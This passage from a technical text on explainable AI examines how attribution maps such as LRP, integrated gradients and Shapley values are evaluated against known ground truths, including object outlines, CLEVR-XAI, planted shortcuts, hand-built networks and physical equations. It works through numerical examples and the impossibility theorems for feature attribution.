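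MambaLIFT shows a sensible way to limit these problems. It fixed its settings on separate calibration images and chose the mean colour as the main replacement in advance. It then ran the comparison on 1,000 new images, with a second run that used blurring instead. It outperformed integrated gradients with both replacements, which is stronger evidence than a larger advantage with only one.

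## Testing maps against a known answer

Removal tests judge a map by how the network responds to a damaged image. Comparing the map with the right answer would be more direct, but this requires a case where the answer is known. Researchers have used object outlines, artificial images, planted shortcuts, hand-built networks and physical equations to provide one. Some of these answers describe what the network does, while others describe only the task it was meant to learn.

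### Object outlines

Many photo collections come with outlines or boxes around the main objects. Localisation scores measure how well a map matches them:

- Pointing game: does the single most relevant pixel lie on the object?
- Intersection over union: highlight all pixels above a threshold, then divide the area that the highlight and the object share by the area that they cover together.
- Mass accuracy: divide the relevance inside the object by the total relevance.
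- Rank accuracy: take as many of the most relevant pixels as the object contains, and find the share that lies inside it.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduces mass accuracy and rank accuracy. Suppose four pixels have relevances of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the object covers the first and third. Mass accuracy is 7/10, because the object's pixels hold 7 of the 10 units of relevance. Rank accuracy is 1/2, because the two most relevant pixels are the first and second, and only the first is on the object. A single very large value can dominate mass accuracy, but it counts as one pixel in rank accuracy.

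Gibaru and Nyiri measured the mass accuracy of VGG-16's maps on 200 pet photographs, using absolute relevance:

| Map | Share of relevance inside the animal |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.736 |
| z+ | 0.816 |
| alpha = 2, beta = 1 with fallback | 0.855 |
| activity-weighted alpha | 0.785 |
| Sinkhorn | 0.642 |
| random | 0.577 |

The random map scores 0.577 because the animals fill about 58% of the image. The z+ rule scores 0.816, but per unit of area it gives the animal only about three times as much relevance as the background. The ranking also differs from the one in the removal test. LRP-0 localises better than the Sinkhorn rule, although its ABPC was far lower.

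An outline is weak ground truth because a network may use the background. Arras and colleagues cite image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or that find a "herd of sheep" in a green, hilly landscape without any sheep. A correct map for such a network puts relevance on the grass and gets a low score. A correct map of the Fisher vector model that recognised horses by a copyright tag would also score low. When the z+ rule puts 18% of the relevance outside the animal, the outline can't show whether the rule misplaced that relevance or the network used the lawn.

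High scores are ambiguous too, since a map that always highlights the main object scores well whatever parts of the image the network used. In the pointing game, even a map that always marks the centre of the image does well. Intersection over union is also higher for maps that cover the whole object, although a network may need only part of it.

### Questions about artificial scenes

Arras and colleagues built their CLEVR-XAI benchmark so that the background carries no information. Each of its 10,000 computer-generated images shows 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface. A network has to answer questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The sphere's pixels are then the ground truth. The question determines which object matters, so a map that highlights every object scores badly.

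They tested a Relation Network, which combines features of the image with a representation of the question and answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table gives the average mass accuracy for these correct answers:

| Method | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|
| z+ rule, with the pixel-bounds rule at the input | 0.85 |
| z+ rule in every layer | 0.80 |
| integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 |
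| guided backpropagation | 0.58 |
| gradient | 0.49 |
| gradient times input | 0.43 |

The settings mattered as much as the method. LRP with the epsilon rule in every layer did very poorly. Integrated gradients reached 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with a black image. LRP's score rose to 0.90 for answers that the network gave with a probability above 0.99999, so the score depends partly on the network.

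The z+ rule does well on CLEVR-XAI even though its maps hardly change with the class being explained, which has no effect on the forward pass. The maps can still change with the question, because a new question changes the forward pass. CLEVR-XAI therefore tests whether a map highlights the sphere a question asks about, but not whether it shows why the network answered "metal" rather than "rubber".

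Arras and colleagues think the demand for class-specific maps is somewhat overstated. An ordinary image classifier detects the same features for every class and only weights them differently in its last layer, so maps for different classes should look similar. This may explain the similarity, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the classifier chose one class over another.

The scores are also optimistic, because Arras and colleagues chose the variant of each method that scored highest on the benchmark, along with the best of ten ways to combine a pixel's three colour values. They acknowledge that users normally have no such score to guide their choice. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend.

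The ground truth also rests on the assumption that only the target object is relevant. To find the tiny cyan sphere, the network may have to compare it with other objects, so some relevance on those objects could be correct. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, because only the object itself shows its colour. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, which they take as evidence that the network mainly relies on the target. But this check uses the maps under test to determine which objects the network used.

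The relevant objects are harder to define for more complex questions. For "How many objects stand to the left of the grey cube?", they could be the cube alone or the cube and everything the network has to count. Arras and colleagues used three definitions for such questions because they saw no single correct one.

### Images assembled from parts

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compare how much the same part of an image matters to two networks, rather than stating its importance in absolute terms. For their benchmark, BAM, they pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene. With the object cut out, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network still reached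 95.5%. The object therefore matters more to the object network, and a good method should give it more relevance in that network than in the scene network.

They also trained ten networks to classify scenes, using images with dogs pasted into them. Dogs appeared in only one of the ten scene classes for the first network, which made them a useful clue, and in all ten for the last, which made them useless. Grad-CAM gave dogs less relevance as they became less useful, but the maps from guided backpropagation barely changed.

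A third test added a dog to a scene and adjusted the dog's pixels until the network's outputs were almost the same as without it. In over 80% of the images, most methods, but not the gradient or Grad-CAM, still gave the region much more relevance than it had without the dog. Yang and Kim did not test LRP by name, but they included gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 in ReLU networks. They suspect that multiplying by the input highlights the dog because it is visible, even though it barely affects the outputs.

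This third test can penalise a correct map. If some of the dog's pixels add 5 points to the score and others subtract 5, the output stays the same, and a signed map should show both effects. Yang and Kim used only the positive values, so the dog would appear to support the class.

*FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), uses computer-generated birds whose beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails can be removed one at a time. The main objection to removal tests is that removing a part makes the image unfamiliar to the network. *FunnyBirds* addresses this by including incomplete birds in the training images. But the reference for judging a map is still the effect of removing a part, which need not equal that part's share of the score.

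### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also deliberately plant a shortcut like the copyright tag. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou, Booth and colleagues reassign the labels so that the original content no longer predicts them, then add a mark that does. If a network is accurate on new images, it must be using the mark. This establishes what the network uses without relying on a map. Zhou and colleagues report several failures among the saliency maps, attention weights and extracted text passages they tested.

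In a separate 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues found that the explanation methods they tested did not reliably reveal unknown shortcuts, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also suggested a shortcut in networks that did not use it. A user who trusted these maps could spend time correcting a problem that did not exist.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested LRP on small image datasets in which an irrelevant feature almost always accompanied a certain class, in both the training and validation images. These conditions resemble those in medical imaging, where data are scarce and a shortcut can raise the measured accuracy.

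Delzer and Bender grouped the LRP maps with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the clustering method that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to find the aeroplane padding. The clusters provided the labels that most of the correction methods in the study need, marking which images contained the shortcut and which did not. They report that SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. These are also the cases in which a person would most need help. The copyright tag, a simple mark in a fixed corner, was much easier to find.

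A planted shortcut, such as a mark added to the image, usually provides only part of the answer. We may know that the network uses the mark but not how much it also uses the rest of the image. A map that puts all its relevance on the mark could then be as wrong as one that misses it.

### Networks with known weights

Even if only one feature predicts the label, training doesn't guarantee that the network uses all of that feature and nothing else. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore designs the data and also sets the network's weights by hand. A method that fails on such a network is hard to trust on a trained one, but passing is weaker evidence because hand-set weights are much tidier than learned ones.

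Similar tests exist for methods that trace routes through transformers. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows what each attention head and MLP does. InterpBench (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains transformers to follow a known circuit, which makes their weights more realistic than Tracr's. Both can show whether a method finds the right components, but they don't determine how much of the output it should attribute to each one.

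### Known equations

For some forecasting problems, the equations that govern the real process are known. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection in a fluid. Its state consists of three numbers that change according to

- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

A ReLU network learned to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. From the equations, Higgs and colleagues computed how the true future state responds to a small change in each number. They turned these rates into three references:

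- the rate itself, as a reference for the gradient
- the rate times the current value, for gradient times input and LRP
- the rate averaged along a path from a baseline and multiplied by the distance from that baseline, for integrated gradients and Shapley values

Apart from the z+ variant of LRP, the two attribution families matched their own references closely. The sizes of their values correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for another kind of method. The same map can therefore pass or fail depending on the reference. Higgs and colleagues treat each reference as ground truth only for the methods it was built to match.

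Higgs and colleagues tested LRP with the epsilon rule in every layer, and with the gamma or z+ rule substituted in the penultimate layer. The signed values from the epsilon and gamma versions had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input. The correlation for the z+ version was 0.68, so changing the rule in one layer made a large difference. They also warn that dropping negative contributions can distort explanations of weather and climate, which often depend on a balance between opposing effects.

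Their most surprising result is that maps could differ most from the physics where the network's forecasts were best. In stable regions of the system, small errors do not grow, so a network can forecast well even if it responds wrongly to its inputs. A correct map of such a network must differ from the physics. The reference, like an object outline, describes the world rather than the network, so a mismatch may come from either the map or the network.

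### Inputs that only cancel noise

A network can be right every time and still use an input that is unrelated to the answer. Suppose one sensor records a signal y plus interference n, and a second sensor records only the interference:

x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n

The network computes f = x₁ − x₂, which always equals y. If n is independent of y, the second sensor alone carries no information about y. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, because it suppresses noise in another input. The twelve uninformative inputs in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data were suppressors too.

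With y = 1, the output is 1 whatever the interference, but the maps vary:

| Interference | Input (x₁, x₂) | LRP-0 | z+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | (3, 2) | (3, −2) | (1, 0) |
| n = −2 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) | (0, 1) |

LRP-0 gives x₂ relevance in both rows. The z+ rule appears to identify the suppressor in the first row but assigns it the whole output in the second. The z+ results differ only because the interference changes sign.

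Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2014, in work on models that read brain recordings. They showed that even a linear model's weights can mislead a reader who takes a large weight to mean that the input is related to the label. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived how a range of explanation methods behave in a two-input example with correlated noise. Most of the methods assigned relevance to the suppressor. In their view, an input should count as important only if it is statistically related to the label. A doctor who reads a map as a list of signs of a disease needs that kind of importance.

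The reply is that the network does use the suppressor. On the input (3, 2), setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 3. A map without x₂ would not show that the network fails when the second sensor breaks. This reply is convincing if the map is meant to describe the network, but it doesn't justify reading the map as a description of the disease.

Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, distinguish "causal validity", whether changing a highlighted region changes the prediction, from "causability", whether the explanation gives an expert a useful understanding that fits medical knowledge. An explanation can have one without the other. A benchmark that counts relevance on a suppressor as an error therefore doesn't test whether the map shows what the network used.

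### Four answers for one network

Restricting the question to the network still leaves more than one answer. We know every weight of the small network, but LRP-0 and the z+ rule assign x₁ different amounts of relevance for class A. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order of adding the inputs, give another answer. For d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

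The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random ordering of all the inputs.

With zero as the value of an absent input, the scores are v(none) = −1, v(x₁) = 5, v(x₂) = −2 and v(both) = 2. There are only two possible orders:

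- x₁ first: x₁ changes the score by 5 − (−1) = 6, then x₂ changes it by 2 − 5 = −3
- x₂ first: x₂ changes the score by −2 − (−1) = −1, then x₁ changes it by 2 − (−2) = 4

The averages are 5 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. Removing each input on its own gives a fourth answer:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | What the numbers mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −3 | 3 | shares under the linear formula that holds at this input |
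| z+ | 2 | 0 | 2 | shares of the score, following only positive contributions |
| Shapley values, baseline zero | 5 | −2 | 3 | average change when the input joins |
| single removal | 4 | −3 | 1 | drop in score when the input alone becomes zero |

None of these rows contains a mistake. The first three methods divide different totals or divide the same total differently, and the fourth does not divide anything. A benchmark that used one row as ground truth would mark the other three as wrong.

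Two methods can disagree even when they have the same baseline and the same total. Integrated gradients moves both inputs from zero to their actual values at the same time. Both hidden units stay active along this path, so the result is (6, −3). The Shapley calculation also evaluates the network at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where hidden unit h₁ is off, which reduces the effect of x₂ from −3 to −1. Higgs and colleagues note that some earlier studies found almost identical results for the two methods, but they are only guaranteed to agree when the effects of the inputs are additive.

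Shapley values also depend on how "absent" is defined. With (0, 1) as the baseline, x₁ gets 4 and x₂ gets 0. Sarpong and Commey describe two common alternatives to a fixed baseline. One replaces absent inputs with values from other examples, regardless of the present inputs. The other averages the output over cases that match the present inputs. The two agree only if the inputs are independent.

The second alternative reduces the suppressor's relevance but does not bring it to zero, even though x₂ alone carries no information about y. Suppose y and n are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, and take the input (3, 2) again. Given only x₁ = 3, the expected output is 1.5, because on average half of x₁ is interference. Given only x₂, the expected output is 0. Adding x₂ first therefore changes nothing, while adding it after x₁ corrects the estimate from 1.5 to 1. The Shapley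 value of x₂ is the average of these two changes, −0.25, compared with −2 for a baseline of zero.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the score for every subset of the inputs. This takes four runs for the small network and over a million for 20 inputs, so software for images has to approximate them. The approximation also causes differences between maps.

Such differences are common in practice. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, and Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A low correlation doesn't show which methods were wrong, if any.

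### What a map alone cannot reveal

A user may hope to avoid this choice by picking a method with good mathematical properties. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that two popular properties can make a map useless for some purposes. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The method is complete: the relevances of the inputs add up to the score minus the score at the baseline, or minus its average over several baselines.
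- The method is linear: if a model is the sum of several models, its map is the sum of their maps.
- The models under consideration include functions with enough bends. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Suppose someone sees only the map and has to decide between two claims about the model, for example that a small increase in one input raises the score or that it lowers it. For any decision rule, take the lowest probability of accepting each claim among all models for which that claim is true. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which is the sum achieved by ignoring the map and tossing a coin. The theorem applies to integrated gradients and Shapley values because both are complete and linear.

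Two models with a single input show why:

- f(x) = ReLU(x)
- g(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 3 · ReLU(x − 4/3)

The models f and g both output 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2. With a baseline of zero, a complete method must therefore assign 2 to x in both models. But raising x from 2 to 2.1 raises f to 2.1 and lowers g to 1.9. If the method is also linear, the same problem arises in models with many inputs, because a model can add up a separate function of this kind for each input.

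The theorem does not cover every LRP rule. For g, LRP-0 gives −2 to x and 4 to the bias, so the input's relevance alone does not add up to the difference in score. The sign of −2 correctly shows that a small increase in x lowers g, but it is misleading about removing x, because setting x to zero lowers g from 2 to 0. A rule outside the theorem may still have the problem the theorem describes. The z+ rule is not linear, because it drops negative contributions, yet it gives x a relevance of 2 in both models and so does not distinguish them either.

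Some methods satisfy both requirements, but the theorem shows that their maps cannot be relied on to answer certain questions about an arbitrary model. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is therefore too loose. The theorem also concerns the worst case. Models like f and g exist, but this does not mean that trained networks often behave like such a pair.

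The theorem does not rule out a narrower test that starts from a stated use of the map. If the map is meant to show whether a small increase in an input raises the score, a researcher can make that change in many inputs of the actual network and count how often the map was right. If it is meant to help people find shortcuts, the researcher can plant shortcuts and count how many people find them, as in the user study with the black border. The result only has to hold for that use and that kind of network, not for every possible model.

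Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once someone has stated the question, running the model repeatedly may answer it better than a map does. For g, comparing the outputs at x = 2 and x = 2.1 is enough to show whether the output rises or falls. A photograph has too many pixels and combinations of pixels to test them all, so a map can still help by suggesting which changes to try first.
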